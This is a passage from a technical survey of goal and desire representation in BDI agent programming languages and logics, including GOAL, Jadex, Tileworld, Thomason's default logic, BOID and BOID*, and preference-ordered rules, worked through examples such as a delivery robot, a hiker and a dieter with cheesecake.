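If s or f already holds, the agent does nothing. Otherwise it runs a plan from P, and it abandons the plan as soon as s or f comes true. If the plan ends and neither is true, the agent starts on P again, whether the plan succeeded or failed.

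One example is a hungry cat that knows there is food on a table. It plans to jump onto a chair and from there to the table. Once it is on the chair, a person moves the chair out of range, and the plan fails. The cat hasn't reached the food, so it keeps the goal and makes a new plan to go by way of a shelf. On the shelf it happens to find other food. Its goal is now achieved, so it drops the rest of the plan and eats. If the person had moved the food instead of the chair, the original plan would have succeeded in getting the cat onto the table, but the cat would still have had the goal because the table would have been empty.

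The failure condition f tests the agent's beliefs, not the world, so it needs care. For the cat, f is that there is no food anywhere. In the written-out version of the example, the cat starts with no beliefs about food and learns about the table only by surveying the room, which is part of a plan for reaching food. If the program treats anything missing from the cat's beliefs as false, as programs in the logic language Prolog do, f is true at the start and the cat gives up before looking around. This could matter in practice, since Winikoff and colleagues' prototype is in Prolog. If f never comes true, the agent can instead keep trying when no plan can work. With the lift broken and the ramp closed, the robot would go through its list of plans over and over without pausing.

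A stored description also lets the agent compare goals. A cat that wants to eat and to scratch the table can do both if it plans to eat the food on the table, but not if it plans to eat the food on the shelf. Winikoff and colleagues therefore have the agent compare the subgoals that each plan might or must produce. The agent also has to add up the resources its goals need. Suppose it has 50 units of energy, a new goal needs 20, and an existing goal has two subgoals that need 25 each. The agent has enough energy for the new goal and either subgoal, but not for all three, which need 70 units.

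Jason programmers can get part of the way without a new construct. Hübner and colleagues show how certain patterns of ordinary AgentSpeak plans can express declarative goals. A simple pattern for reaching a room might be:

```
+!at(R) : at(R)         <- true.
+!at(R) : lift(working) <- take_lift(R); ?at(R).
```

A robot that is already in the room uses the first plan, which does nothing. The second plan ends by testing whether the robot believes it has arrived (the question mark denotes this test), so a ride to the wrong floor counts as a failure. The programmer needs another plan to stop the robot if the goal comes true partway through.

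### A language built on goal descriptions

de Boer and colleagues go further with their language, GOAL. A GOAL agent has a belief base and a goal base, both of which are sets of logical formulas, and rules for choosing actions by looking at the two. One of their examples is a shopping agent whose user wants two books, one of them Bratman's on intentions. The agent has four rules, which apply to any book it has the goal of having bought:

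```
on the user's home page or the cart page    ->  go to the shop
at the shop, and the book isn't in the cart ->  search for it
on the book's own page                      ->  put it in the cart
the book is in the cart                     ->  pay
```

After the agent has put the first book in the cart, one rule lets it pay at once and another lets it go back to the shop for the second book. The program doesn't determine which rule it follows. When the agent has paid for a book and believes it has bought it, GOAL automatically removes the goal of having bought that book. The goal of having bought both books stays until the agent believes it has bought both.

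The GOAL home page still describes blind commitment as the default. Under this strategy, which comes from the BDI logics, an agent drops a goal only once it believes it has achieved it. A GOAL robot behind a closed fire door therefore keeps its goal unless the programmer has written a rule that drops it. Winikoff and colleagues chose the open-minded strategy as their default, so their failure condition, f, is normally that the goal has become impossible.

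The goal base also avoids several of the problems that the logics had with desires. GOAL takes the logical consequences of each goal separately and never combines goals. An agent can have the goal of being at home and the goal of being at the movies without having the goal of being in both places at once. Likewise, the woman who would like a dog and would like a cat need not have the goal of owning both. The dental patient does not have pain as a goal, because pain follows from the filling only together with her beliefs, and GOAL adds only what follows from the goal by logic alone. She still has the goal that her tooth be filled or pulled, since that follows logically from the goal that it be filled.

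But GOAL handles the smoker badly. He can have both smoking and not smoking as goals, because each goal has to be consistent only with itself. However, an agent can't have a goal that it believes is already achieved. If he knows that he isn't smoking at the moment, "not smoking" counts as achieved and disappears, leaving only the goal of smoking. He needs a goal that stays in force while it is satisfied.

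Winikoff and colleagues complained instead that GOAL's rules only react to the current situation and can't contain a sequence of steps. GOAL now lets programmers group rules into modules, so the agent can concentrate on only some of its goals at a time.

### Kinds of goal

Jadex has a goal type that would suit the smoker. Its four types come from an earlier system, JAM:

| Type | What it calls for | Example from the Jadex guide |
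|---|---|---|
| Achieve | Bringing about a state | A player in a strategy game gets hold of resources |
| Maintain | Keeping a state once it holds | A reactor stays below a certain temperature |
| Perform | Doing something, with no particular result | A robot wanders around looking for waste |
| Query | Getting a piece of information | A cleaning robot finds out where a waste bin is |

An achieve goal doesn't specify the means, so the player could negotiate with other players or look for the resources itself. A query goal starts a plan only if the agent's beliefs don't already contain the answer, so a cleaning robot that knows where the bin is drives straight there. A perform goal has no end state, so it is the closest of the four to the old goal-to-do.

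A maintain goal does nothing as long as its condition holds. If a reactor gets too hot, for example, the goal starts plans to cool it, then goes idle again when the temperature is back to normal. Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues (2010), in *On the life-cycle of BDI agent goals*, point out that an agent may never drop such a goal. If the delivery robot had a maintain goal to keep its battery above 20 per cent, it would go to the dock whenever the reading fell too low, without anyone posting a new request, though the programmer would still have to choose the threshold.

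### Option, active, suspended, dropped

Because Jadex stores a goal as an object separate from any plan, it can also record the goal's current state. A newly adopted goal starts as an *option*. A deliberation procedure decides which options become *active*, and only active goals can start plans. If a more important goal conflicts with an active one, the procedure can turn the active goal back into an option. A goal can also have its own context condition, separate from those of its plans, and Jadex keeps the goal *suspended* while that condition is false. The agent can *drop* a goal from any of these states.

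A Jadex option is close to a desire. The agent has it but isn't acting on it, and Jadex allows it to conflict with other adopted goals.

These states can represent three reasons why a parcel for room 214 is still in the robot's tray on a Sunday when the doors are locked. The delivery goal is dropped if the robot has abandoned the delivery, suspended if the robot is waiting for the door to open, and an option if a more important goal has displaced it. A suspended goal becomes available again when someone unlocks the door, and an option does when the more important goal no longer takes priority, but a dropped goal does not return. The programmer writes the conditions that determine which of these happens.

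Braubach and Pokahr stress that suspending a goal should save the work already done, so that the agent can continue from that point. The Thangarajah framework covers dropping, aborting, suspending and resuming goals at any time, even while plans and subgoals are running. For instance, a robot that suspends a delivery halfway up a ramp has to deal with its unfinished plan.

### Goals with nothing to do yet

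BDI languages usually assume that an active goal has a plan. If the agent runs out of plans, the goal fails. Braubach and Pokahr discuss two cases where this assumption is wrong. With a *long-term goal*, the agent has no suitable plan now but expects to find one later. With an *interest goal*, the agent doesn't expect to be able to help bring about the outcome but still wants it, as a football fan wants a team to win.

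Not everyone would count the second case as a goal. *Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) defines a goal partly as something the agent "has chosen to put effort into bringing about", and the fan puts in no effort. Braubach and Pokahr reply that an agent can have a goal while it waits for a chance to act, or for someone else to act. In the meantime, the agent might learn a new plan, and it should avoid working against the goal.

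To support this, they add a *paused* state inside the active state. An ordinary goal fails when it runs out of plans, but a goal the programmer has marked as recurring pauses instead. The programmer can have Jadex retry the goal after a fixed delay, when some belief becomes true, or on an explicit command. A paused goal still counts as active, so it can keep conflicting, less important goals from becoming active.

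Their example is a market where software agents trade books for human owners. An owner's order names the book and gives a starting price, a limit price and a deadline. The buying agent turns the order into this goal, shown here in simplified notation:

```
purchase_book
    recur       true
    delay       10,000 milliseconds
    target      the order is marked "done"
    drop when   the time is past the order's deadline
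```

At first, no seller may be asking a price the buyer will accept. An ordinary achieve goal would then fail, but the buyer's goal pauses for ten seconds and then triggers another round of negotiation. Meanwhile, the buyer's acceptable price rises linearly from the starting price to the limit, while the seller's falls.

Suppose the buyer starts at $10 with a limit of $20, the seller starts at $22 with a limit of $12, and both have 100 seconds. After 50 seconds, the buyer will pay $15 and the seller wants $17, so the round fails and the goal pauses again. After 60 seconds both prices are $16, and they trade.

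The seller agent has an interest goal. The goal recurs, but no delay or condition makes the agent try again, and the agent has no plan for achieving it. The agent does have a plan for answering buyers' requests, and when a request leads to a sale, the goal's target condition becomes true.

The seller arguably doesn't need a goal, since the plan that makes the sale responds to the buyer's message. Braubach and Pokahr answer that without interest goals the programmer would have to record the order in some other form, such as a belief. The seller's code would then look quite different from the buyer's, although both carry out an owner's order. This is an argument about convenience, which they illustrate with the example but don't test by measuring whether programmers work faster or make fewer mistakes. The new goals also require the programmer to specify more. A recurring goal no longer ends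 when its plans run out, so without the deadline the buyer would keep looking for a book that nobody sells.

### How often to reconsider

An agent that keeps its goals for a long time risks keeping them too long. Researchers have studied this problem in Tileworld, a testbed that Pollack and Ringuette presented in *Introducing The Tileworld* (1990). A simulated robot moves around a grid and scores points by filling holes with tiles, while the simulated world changes unpredictably. Experimenters can adjust both the robot and the world. Pollack and Ringuette hypothesized that the best way to manage deliberation depends largely on the agent's world.

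Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested how an agent's commitment to its plans affects its performance. They used a simplified Tileworld, where the agent scores by reaching a hole before it disappears. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent, how long planning took, and how many steps of a plan the agent carried out before reconsidering, from one step for a cautious agent to the whole plan for a bold one. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the highest score it could have got. Bold agents were more effective when the world changed slowly, while cautious agents tended to be more effective when it changed quickly.

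Planning time also matters. Suppose a hole is ten moves away, each move takes one unit of time, and each round of deliberation takes two. The bold agent deliberates once and arrives after 12 units, while the cautious agent deliberates before every move and takes 30. If the hole lasts for 20 units, only the bold agent scores. But if the hole disappears just after the bold agent's first move, that agent makes nine more moves for nothing, while the cautious agent notices the next time it deliberates. If deliberation takes only a tenth of a unit, the bold agent takes 10.1 units and the cautious one 11, so deliberating before every move adds little delay.

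Tileworld's developers later repeated and extended these experiments with an improved version of the testbed. They again found that the environment strongly affects how much an agent gains from sticking to its intentions. Ideally, an agent would reconsider its intentions exactly when doing so would change them, but it usually can't know that without reconsidering.

Declarative goals partly solve this problem. Checking after every step whether the success condition s or the failure condition f has become true usually takes much less computation than weighing all the alternatives again. A bold agent that checked would stop walking towards a hole that had disappeared, though it would still miss a better hole that had opened up nearby.

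In all of these experiments, the agent's desire is to score points, and the experimenters decide what earns them. The results are therefore relevant to when an agent should give up on a particular hole, but not to when it should drop its desire to reach holes.

### Who writes the top-level goals

Many of the goals in these programs are subgoals that a plan posts while pursuing another goal. A plan for a subgoal can post further subgoals. The top goal in each chain is not posted to serve another goal, and in all of these systems a person supplies it, directly or through a rule.

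The Jadex programmer lists the agent's initial goals in a definition file, together with its initial beliefs and its plans. Jadex can also create goals while the agent runs, either from within a plan or when a condition becomes true, but the programmer writes the plan and the condition. In the book market, the agents form their top-level goals from orders that human owners type in, and Braubach and Pokahr describe these goals as expressing the owners' motivations. The GOAL shopping agent adopts the goal of buying a book when its user tells it to. The delivery robot takes no orders from a user, but its goal comes from plan d0, in which a programmer decided that the robot should deliver a parcel in the tray.

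Thangarajah and colleagues explicitly assume that goals "are specified at design time, and do not change during execution". Only a goal's status changes, as the agent adopts, suspends, resumes or finishes with it.

Methods for checking agent programs also take the goals as given. Dennis and colleagues run an agent through every combination of inputs it might receive, to show that it never deliberately chooses what it believes to be unsafe and that it always tries to achieve its goals. They have checked agents for search and rescue, satellites and cruise control this way. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) is about the same kind of checking for a language based on GOAL. A robot that collects umbrellas whenever its battery reading is even could pass such a check if it collected them safely.

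Some newer agents can write their own plans. *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning* (Sardina and Padgham, 2007) added goals that make the agent plan ahead. *Extending BDI Agents with Robust Program Execution, Adaptive Plan Library* (Xu, 2020) has an agent generate a new plan when no ready-made one exists or works. It also lets the agent add plans to its library and remove ones that no longer suit its surroundings. If the lift were broken and the ramp closed, such a robot might work out a third way to room 214, but someone would still have had to give it the goal of getting there.

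## Deriving goals from desires the agent already has

In all the programs described so far, a person supplies the top-level goals or writes the rule that posts them. An agent with desires could do part of this work itself. It would check which desires currently apply, discard the ones it believes it can't satisfy, and choose among those that conflict. The remaining desires would be its goals. The usual logics of desire are a poor basis for this, because they either forbid conflicting desires or imply that an agent with two conflicting desires wants everything. Dignum and colleagues mentioned default logic as a way to avoid this problem, and some researchers had already begun to build on it.

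### Rules with exceptions

A default rule lets an agent draw a conclusion unless something it knows or has already concluded contradicts it. For example, someone who hears about a bird may assume it flies, unless they know it is a penguin. Raymond Reiter published a logic of such rules in 1980.

Default rules can conflict. Thomason (2010), in *Desires and Defaults*, gives the example of a man wondering about his porch light. He has a reason to believe it is off, because he asked his daughter to turn it off. He also has a reason to believe it is on, because it was on when he last saw it. As default rules, with "true" for a condition that always holds, his reasons are:

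```
true -> the light is off
true -> the light is on
```

Applying either rule blocks the other, so he can reach two sets of conclusions, one with the light off and one with it on. Reiter called such a set an extension. To test whether a set E is an extension, one starts from the known facts and applies every rule whose condition one has derived and whose conclusion doesn't contradict E. If this produces exactly E and its logical consequences, E is an extension. The set containing only "the light is off" passes, since the first rule produces it and the second rule's conclusion contradicts it. The empty set fails, because nothing in it blocks either rule.

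This approach handles the smoker who wants a cigarette and also wants not to have one. One default rule for each desire gives one extension in which he smokes and another in which he doesn't, and his house doesn't burn down in either.

### Thomason's logic of desires

Thomason, who first published his proposal in 2000, points out that people often revise their goals as they plan. For example, someone planning a vacation may find that it would cost too much and involve too much travelling, and so decide to visit fewer places.

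He represents both beliefs and desires as default rules. In one example a hiker thinks it will rain, believes that she will get wet if it does, and would rather not get wet:

```
B: true -> rain
B: rain -> wet
D: rain -> not wet
```

If all three rules had equal priority, there would be two extensions. In one the hiker gets wet, and in the other she stays dry in the rain only because she wants to. To rule out this wishful thinking, Thomason gives belief rules priority. A desire rule cannot apply if belief rules whose conditions the agent has already derived lead to the opposite conclusion. Without this restriction, a man who had left his umbrella at home and wanted it within the hour could conclude that he would have it by then, and so plan just to wait.

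When several extensions remain, the agent adopts goals by choosing one of them. Thomason calls the desires the agent begins with "wishes" and those in the chosen extension "wants". Wishes correspond to desires in the BDI literature, and wants to goals.

The hiker faces such a choice once she is wet. She would like to change into dry clothes, but walking home to get them would add two hours to her walk, and she doesn't want to walk that far. In one extension she makes the long walk and gets dry clothes, and in the other she avoids the walk and stays wet. The logic doesn't rank the two, though a hiker who hates being wet and enjoys walking would find the choice easy. Thomason thinks that numerical utilities should settle such conflicts in general, but he doubts that they would help this hiker much. Utilities work best when similar decisions recur and there are good scales for measuring the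 stakes.

But preferences should not settle conflicts between beliefs. Suppose a robot wants the top of block C to be clear. It has some reason to believe that block A is on C and some reason to believe that block B is, but only one block fits there. The robot gets two extensions, each with its own plan. Choosing the more attractive plan would be a mistake, since that plan may rest on the false belief. Thomason suggests that if a failed attempt does no harm, the robot can try one plan and fall back on the other.

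### Wanting decaf doesn't make it available

Giving beliefs priority doesn't stop every kind of wishful thinking. Thomason's counterexample has two rules:

```
D: true       -> have decaf
B: have decaf -> decaf is available
```

The belief is reasonable, because nobody can have decaf where there is none. But the agent has no other information about the decaf, so no belief overrides its desire. The only extension therefore contains both conclusions, which means the agent has inferred that decaf is available from its desire for some.

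Thomason partly defends the result. The extension correctly describes the best outcome compatible with the agent's beliefs, but it isn't much use to an agent that has to decide what to do.

He solves this by making planning part of the choice of goals. The agent first computes an extension from its belief and desire rules, as before, and then adds a sequence of actions. It next sets the desire rules aside and checks that its beliefs and those actions are enough to produce everything in the extension, including the outcomes it wants. If the agent believes that decaf is available, having decaf follows from ordering it, and the desire becomes a goal. No sequence of actions passes the check if the agent has no belief about whether decaf is available.

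This check seems too strict, because every extension must contain all the desires that don't conflict with a belief or with another desire. Suppose the agent also wants a newspaper and knows where to buy one. The desire for decaf is still in every extension, and no plan can guarantee the decaf, so every candidate fails. The agent therefore doesn't adopt the goal of buying a newspaper, because it isn't sure it can get decaf.

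### Beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires

*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) includes obligations and separate rules for what the agent has already decided to do, both of which Thomason's logic lacks. BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, and the agent has a set of default rules for each.

An agent with four kinds of rule can have fifteen kinds of conflict: four within a single kind, six between two kinds, four among three, and one among all four. Many of these occur in daily life, such as when a person ought to visit their mother-in-law this weekend but has no time, or would like a nap but intends to catch a plane.

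A priority function resolves these conflicts by giving each rule a number, with lower numbers taking precedence. The agent builds its extension as follows:

```
1. Start with the observations.
2. Find the rules that can apply: those whose condition is in
   the set and whose conclusion the set doesn't contradict.
3. Apply the one with the lowest number, and add its conclusion
   and whatever follows logically.
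4. Repeat from step 2 until no rule adds anything.
```

One of the conflicts that Broersen and colleagues list is about a conference. The agent intends to go and would like a luxury hotel, but has an obligation not to stay in one. In the following variant, the agent ought to take a cheap room and would like to stay near the conference site, where it believes there are no cheap rooms:

```
1  B: cheap room -> not near the site
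2  B: near the site -> not a cheap room
3  I: true -> go to the conference
4  O: go to the conference -> cheap room
5  D: go to the conference -> near the site
```

There are no observations, so the agent starts with an empty set. Only rule 3 can apply, and it adds going to the conference. Rules 4 and 5 can now apply, and the agent uses rule 4 because it has the lower number, adding the cheap room. Now rule 1 can apply. Rule 5 still can too, because the set doesn't yet rule out a room near the site, but rule 1 has the lower number, so the agent concludes that it won't be near the site, which blocks rule 5. The agent goes to the conference and stays in a cheap room some distance away.

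If rules 4 and 5 swap numbers, the agent first adds the room near the site. It then concludes from rule 2 that the room won't be cheap, which blocks the obligation. The agent's beliefs, desires and obligations stay the same, and only the ranking changes.

The belief rules need the lowest numbers so that the agent applies them before its desires. If it had applied the desire before rule 1, its set would have contained both a cheap room and a room near the site, and it would have looked for a hotel that it believes doesn't exist.

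### Four types of agent

Four kinds of rule can be ranked in 24 orders. Broersen and colleagues keep only the six in which beliefs come first. They name each order by its initials, so that in a BOID agent obligations come before intentions and intentions before desires. Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre (2005), in *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture*, classify the agents by which attitudes override which:

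| Type | Ranking | Orders |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Beliefs override everything else | All six |
| Stable | Intentions override obligations and desires | BIOD, BIDO |
| Social | Obligations override desires | BIOD, BOID, BODI |
| Selfish | Desires override obligations | BIDO, BDIO, BDOI |

The types overlap. The agent that took the cheap room is realistic, stable and social, and after the swap it is still realistic and stable but selfish. A stable agent that intends to go to the cinema and then remembers an obligation to visit its mother still goes to the cinema, unless something makes it reconsider. "Realistic" here means only that a desire never displaces a belief. It has little to do with the realism axiom in Cohen and Levesque's logic, under which everything the agent believes is also a goal.

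Ranking whole categories is crude, since few people put every obligation above every desire. The 2005 article also allows partial orders, in which neither category generally comes first. The agent may then have several extensions, and the full architecture adds a component that chooses one of them.

Broersen and colleagues also give a reason to complete the extensions before choosing between them. In an example they borrow, Al has promised one task to Bob and another to Chris, and he can't do both. If he isn't going to do Bob's task, he ought to tell Bob. Suppose Bob's task is trivial, but Bob would think Al very unreliable if he heard nothing. If Al compares only the two tasks, he won't take this into account, because he has no duty to tell Bob anything until he decides not to do Bob's task. The duty does appear in the completed extension in which he doesn't do it.

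### Where the procedure goes wrong

In a 2020 talk, one of the architecture's designers went over cases that it handles badly. Broersen (2020), in *How to make the BOID ethical (and other observations)*, describes an agent with these rules, in which intentions rank above obligations and obligations above desires:

```
I: true  -> go to the party
I: drive -> don't drink
O: party -> drink with friends
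D: party -> drive
```

The agent first adds the party. Its intention not to drink if it drives can't apply yet, because it hasn't decided to drive. The obligation comes next, so the agent adds drinking, and then it adds driving because of its desire. The condition of the intention not to drink is now true, but its conclusion contradicts the drinking already in the set, so the agent goes to the party, drinks and drives.

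Broersen puts a question mark after saying that the procedure goes wrong here, but the result seems clearly wrong, because the agent violates an intention that ranks above both of the rules that defeated it. A person with the same intention would infer that if they drink, they shouldn't drive. The procedure applies rules only from condition to conclusion, so the agent never makes this inference.

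Broersen also returns to the dentist example. An agent wants to visit its dentist, who has bought a Tesla that the agent would like to see, and it believes that visits to the dentist hurt. Its extension contains both the visit and the pain. The agent doesn't want the pain, and it has no reason to expect any, since it hasn't decided to go. The extension is a single unlabeled set, so it doesn't record which members are beliefs and which are goals. Broersen and colleagues had already remarked that a set of desires shouldn't simply include the agent's beliefs.

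Another problem is that a BOID agent resolves its conflicts before it looks for a plan. Broersen asks why an agent should consider a proposition when resolving conflicts if the agent has no way to make it true. Suppose the selfish conference-goer has chosen a room near the site and then finds that every hotel there is full. The desire has already overridden the obligation to take a cheap room, though the agent can't satisfy it. Thomason's logic avoids this by checking plans as part of selecting goals.

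### The forgotten toothpaste

So far, every desire in an extension comes from a rule that someone has entered. Thomason regards this as a basic limitation, because default logic provides no way to infer new rules. Wassel and Thomason begin to address it in *Towards a formalization of the formation and practicalization of goals*.

Their example is a traveller who unpacks in a hotel and finds that he has forgotten his toothpaste. Later, on his way to an appointment, he passes a drugstore, decides on the spot to buy some, and does. Childhood training gave him a standing desire to brush his teeth at bedtime, but he has never had a standing desire for toothpaste.

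Wassel and Thomason connect the two desires with a metarule, which is a rule for deriving rules:

```
If    "in circumstances C, do action A" is a desire,
and   A requires resource R,
then  "in circumstances C, have R" is also a desire,
      with the same priority.
```

To plan, the agent already needs to know which resources an action requires. Brushing teeth requires toothpaste, so the traveller acquires a desire for toothpaste.

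When he notices that he has no toothpaste, the desire becomes a provisional goal, and he looks for a plan. He could buy toothpaste at a drugstore, but he doesn't know where one is and has no time to find out, so the plan fails. The failure leads him to form a further desire, to know where a drugstore is. When he walks past one, he satisfies that desire, which reactivates the plan. The new desire also depends on the original one, because if he no longer had any reason to brush his teeth that evening, he would no longer care where a drugstore is.

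Wassel and Thomason argue that this is more than posting ordinary subgoals. On the usual BDI account, an agent needs a complete plan before it can form an intention, and the traveller never had one. Jadex's recurring goal is the closest equivalent in the programming languages, but the programmer has to specify when the agent should try again, whereas the traveller works out what to look for from his failed plan.

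The metarule doesn't explain why he starts thinking about toothpaste when he does. The derived desire has the same condition as the original one, so strictly it arises at bedtime, when he may be far from any drugstore. Wassel and Thomason acknowledge that people spend most of the day without thinking about toothpaste. Something has to connect seeing a half-empty washbag with a need that will arise that evening. They attribute this connection to memory and attention, and doubt that logic is the right tool for describing it.

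### The cheesecake problem

Wassel and Thomason rank desires individually instead of by category. Following the philosopher John Horty, they treat an agent's motives as default rules with priorities, and they allow some pairs to have no ranking. Hunger usually leads a person to eat when there is food, but a desire to lose weight may override it for a while. If someone lying in bed has equally strong ambition and laziness, the default rules produce two extensions, and the person has to choose between them somehow.

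They also suggest that an agent's existing commitments could raise the priority of the goals it has adopted. A computer scientist who has promised to attend a family reunion would need a strong reason to accept an invitation to speak at a conference that day. This would make the filter in the 1988 architecture a matter of degree, though they don't work out how an agent would keep its priorities up to date.

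Priorities don't help with the following case. A diner on a diet sees a slice of cheesecake and is equally motivated to eat it and to keep to the diet:

```
D: true -> eat the cheesecake
D: true -> keep to the diet
```

There are two extensions, one with the cheesecake and one with the diet. A sensible person might order a low-calorie dessert instead, which would do little harm to the diet and reduce the craving. This option appears in neither extension, because no rule has it as a conclusion. Changing the priorities would only determine which of the two desires takes precedence.

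Wassel and Thomason reject the obvious fix, a rule that the diner wants a low-calorie dessert, because by assumption the diner has no such desire. A designer could instead replace the desire for cheesecake with a desire for something sweet, which the diner could satisfy without breaking the diet. But then the designer, not the agent, would have found the compromise, and this diner wants cheesecake in particular.

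The problem arises because a desire in an extension is either satisfied or not. If the diner could score each option out of ten for pleasure and for the diet, cheesecake might get 10 and 0, no dessert 0 and 10, and the low-calorie dessert 6 and 8. The compromise would then have the highest total. Wassel and Thomason conclude that such cases may require fundamental changes to the logic, and they leave the problem open.

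### Reasoning back from a purpose

Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) revise the BOID architecture and call their version BOID*. They think default rules suit reactions, in which an agent observes something and responds, but not the pursuit of a purpose. For example, someone who buys pasta for dinner is acting because of a dinner that hasn't happened yet and so can't be observed.

BOID* therefore represents desires and obligations with rules of the form "in order to achieve A, do B". The agent applies them by abduction, which means reasoning from a result back to something that would produce it. Abduction is an unreliable way to learn facts. If birds fly and some animal flies, the animal may still be a bat. It makes more sense for choosing a means, since the agent is looking for an action that would lead to the result. For the pasta dinner, the rules are:

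```
D: have dinner
D: in order to have dinner, buy pasta
I: in order to buy pasta, go to the supermarket
```

The agent reasons backward from having dinner to going to the supermarket. It then reverses the chain and stores it as ordinary intentions: go to the supermarket, buy pasta if it goes there, and have dinner if it buys pasta. The next time the agent computes an extension, these rules produce all three steps in order.

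The same approach handles the decaf example. The agent wants decaf and believes it can have decaf only if some is available. Since the second rule now describes a requirement, the agent can't use it to conclude that decaf is available. Instead, it intends to have decaf if there is some. If it knows there is none, it intends not to have decaf.

In BOID*, some of the priorities also have reasons. Suppose an agent has promised to meet a friend for lunch and on the way sees a drowning child. In the original architecture, the programmer would have to give the rule "if a child is drowning, help" precedence over "if you promised, meet your friend". In BOID*, the agent ought to help to save a life, and ought to meet the friend to keep its promise. It ranks the two purposes, decides to help, and lowers the priority of its earlier intention to have lunch.

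This is an improvement, because one ranking of general purposes could settle many particular conflicts. But someone still has to supply both the purposes and the ranking. Each chain starts from what Pandžić and colleagues call a "projective", something the agent pursues without further reason, such as saving lives or having decaf.

In the cheesecake example, a low-calorie dessert could serve two purposes, easing the craving and keeping to the diet. A BOID* agent gives the dessert no extra weight for serving both, because it builds each candidate set of goals from a single chain.

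### One list of acceptable outcomes

The BOID family has separate rules for desires and intentions. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015), in *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, replace them with a single kind of rule that lists acceptable outcomes in order of preference. On Saturdays, for example, Alice would most like to visit her friend John. If she can't, she would like to visit her parents, who live near him, and failing that she will watch a movie at home:

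```
Saturday -> visit John, else visit parents, else watch a movie
```

When no other rule interferes, all of her attitudes come from this list. Every outcome on it is a desire, and the first is her goal. Her intention is the first outcome consistent with her beliefs. Her "social intention" is the first outcome consistent with both her beliefs and the norms that apply to her.

| Situation | Goal | Intention | Social intention |
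|---|---|---|---|
| John is at home | Visit John | Visit John | Visit John |
| John is away | Visit John | Visit parents | Visit parents |
| John is under house arrest and may not have visitors | Visit John | Visit John | Visit parents |

Alice keeps the goal of visiting John even when she knows that he is away. Most theorists wouldn't call this a goal, because she believes she can't achieve it. What Governatori and colleagues call an intention is closer to the usual idea of a goal, and it lacks the persistence that Bratman considered essential to intentions. The agent works out its attitudes afresh from the current facts, and Governatori and colleagues acknowledge that their logic can't represent persistence or how an agent drops a goal it has reached.

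The lists do give the agent a fallback when its first choice is impossible, and they sometimes produce a compromise. Suppose John is ill, and a second rule applies under which Alice would rather not visit him, but if she does, the visit should be short. She hasn't seen him for a long time, so she gives the first rule precedence. Her goals are then to visit John and to keep the visit short. The diner could reach a similar compromise with the list "cheesecake, else a low-calorie dessert" and a stronger rule against cheesecake. But someone would have to put the low-calorie dessert on the list, and Wassel and Thomason's diner doesn't want it.

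Another advantage, which Governatori and colleagues prove, is that the time needed to compute all of an agent's attitudes grows only in proportion to the size of its set of rules and facts. This matters for applications such as business processes, which they expect to involve thousands of rules.

Their logic can also derive new desires from beliefs. Alice usually brings John a box of chocolates when she visits, so if she wants to visit him, she also wants to bring chocolates. But the same form of inference implies that dental patients desire pain. Governatori and colleagues accept that such a patient intends to suffer some pain. Wassel and Thomason's metarule is safer in this respect because it covers only what an action requires, such as an appointment to have a tooth filled, and not everything that comes with it, such as the pain.

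### Who supplies the first desires

These methods let an agent set aside a desire that its beliefs rule out, choose between conflicting desires, and acquire a desire for something it needs. The delivery robot, for instance, needs a charged battery to deliver parcels. Under the metarule, it could derive the desire for a charged battery from its desire to deliver parcels, so a programmer would not have to enter the second desire separately.

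But all of the methods start from desires that the agent already has. In Thomason's logic these desires are a set of rules, and he notes that a realistic agent would need far too many to enter by hand. Wassel and Thomason mention that the traveller's desire to brush his teeth comes from his upbringing, but they don't model this. A BOID* agent has, by definition, no reason for its projectives. Alice's list of outcomes would typically come from the designer. Broersen makes a similar point about obligations when he says that the "real moral source" for a BOID agent is "the programmer who provided" its rules.

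Thomason suspects that logic may not be the source of an agent's first desires, since "in many cases, desires seem to be felt, rather than concluded". None of these systems restricts what the first desires can be about, so the robot could keep its rule of collecting umbrellas whenever its battery reading is even, and the metarule might also lead it to want a bag to carry them in.

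## Where an agent's first desires could come from

The delivery robot can derive its desire for a charged battery from its desire to deliver parcels. It might want to deliver parcels because it wants to please the people in the office, but then one can ask why it wants to please them. This chain of desires can't be endless, because no program could store it. The chain could loop, so that the robot charges so it can deliver and delivers to earn its next charge, but a robot with neither desire would have no reason to acquire the pair. So at least one desire has to be basic, meaning that the agent doesn't derive it from another of its desires.

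A basic desire can still have a cause. Luck and d'Inverno (1998), in *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption*, describe a similar regress among agents instead of desires. They count anything that serves someone's goal as an agent, so a table is an agent while it holds up a person's computer, and it gets its goal from that person. If every agent got its goals from another agent, the regress would never end, so Luck and d'Inverno define an autonomous agent as one that generates its own goals.

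They also report a remark by the philosopher Aaron Sloman that a subgoal sometimes "comes to be valued as an end" because the agent has forgotten the reason for it. A robot that forgot why it kept its battery charged might keep charging it after the office had closed for good. Its desire to keep the battery charged would then be basic, but the robot could acquire it this way only because it once wanted something else.

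### A person supplies them

In the programs described so far, a designer or user supplies the basic desires, which seems right for a tool. The people in the office bought the robot to move parcels. If it developed desires that nobody had chosen, they would have to find out what it wanted before they could rely on it. Wassel and Thomason accept that in many applications one can treat the agent's goals as an input, like its map of the building.

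They add that a fully autonomous agent would have to generate suitable goals itself. Coddington gives a practical reason in *Motivations for MADbot*. A Mars rover has few opportunities to communicate with ground control, and it should do something useful between them. Nobody can predict every time it will need to recharge or send back pictures.

This reply shows that people can't supply all of an agent's goals one at a time. But the agent's basic desires could still come from its designer, who could supply a rule that generates goals when the rover needs them. The rover would still be a tool, and its rules would reflect what some scientists wanted from Mars.

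### Drives and thresholds

A drive is an internal variable, such as battery charge, that produces goals as its value changes. *A survey of motivation frameworks for intelligent systems* (Hawes, 2011) divides the design problem into three parts: how to represent the system's needs as drives, how to generate particular goals from those drives in the current situation, and how to choose which goals to act on.

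Coddington's MADbot is a planning system for robots that covers the first two parts and leaves most of the third for later. She calls its drives "motivations" and gives each one a name, a value that measures its current strength, and an importance, which is meant to settle conflicts. If the rover needs to recharge and also sees an interesting rock, for example, recharging is more important. Four of the motivations generate goals when a value crosses a fixed threshold:

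| Motivation | What it monitors | Threshold | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conserve energy | Battery charge | Below 40 units | Recharge |
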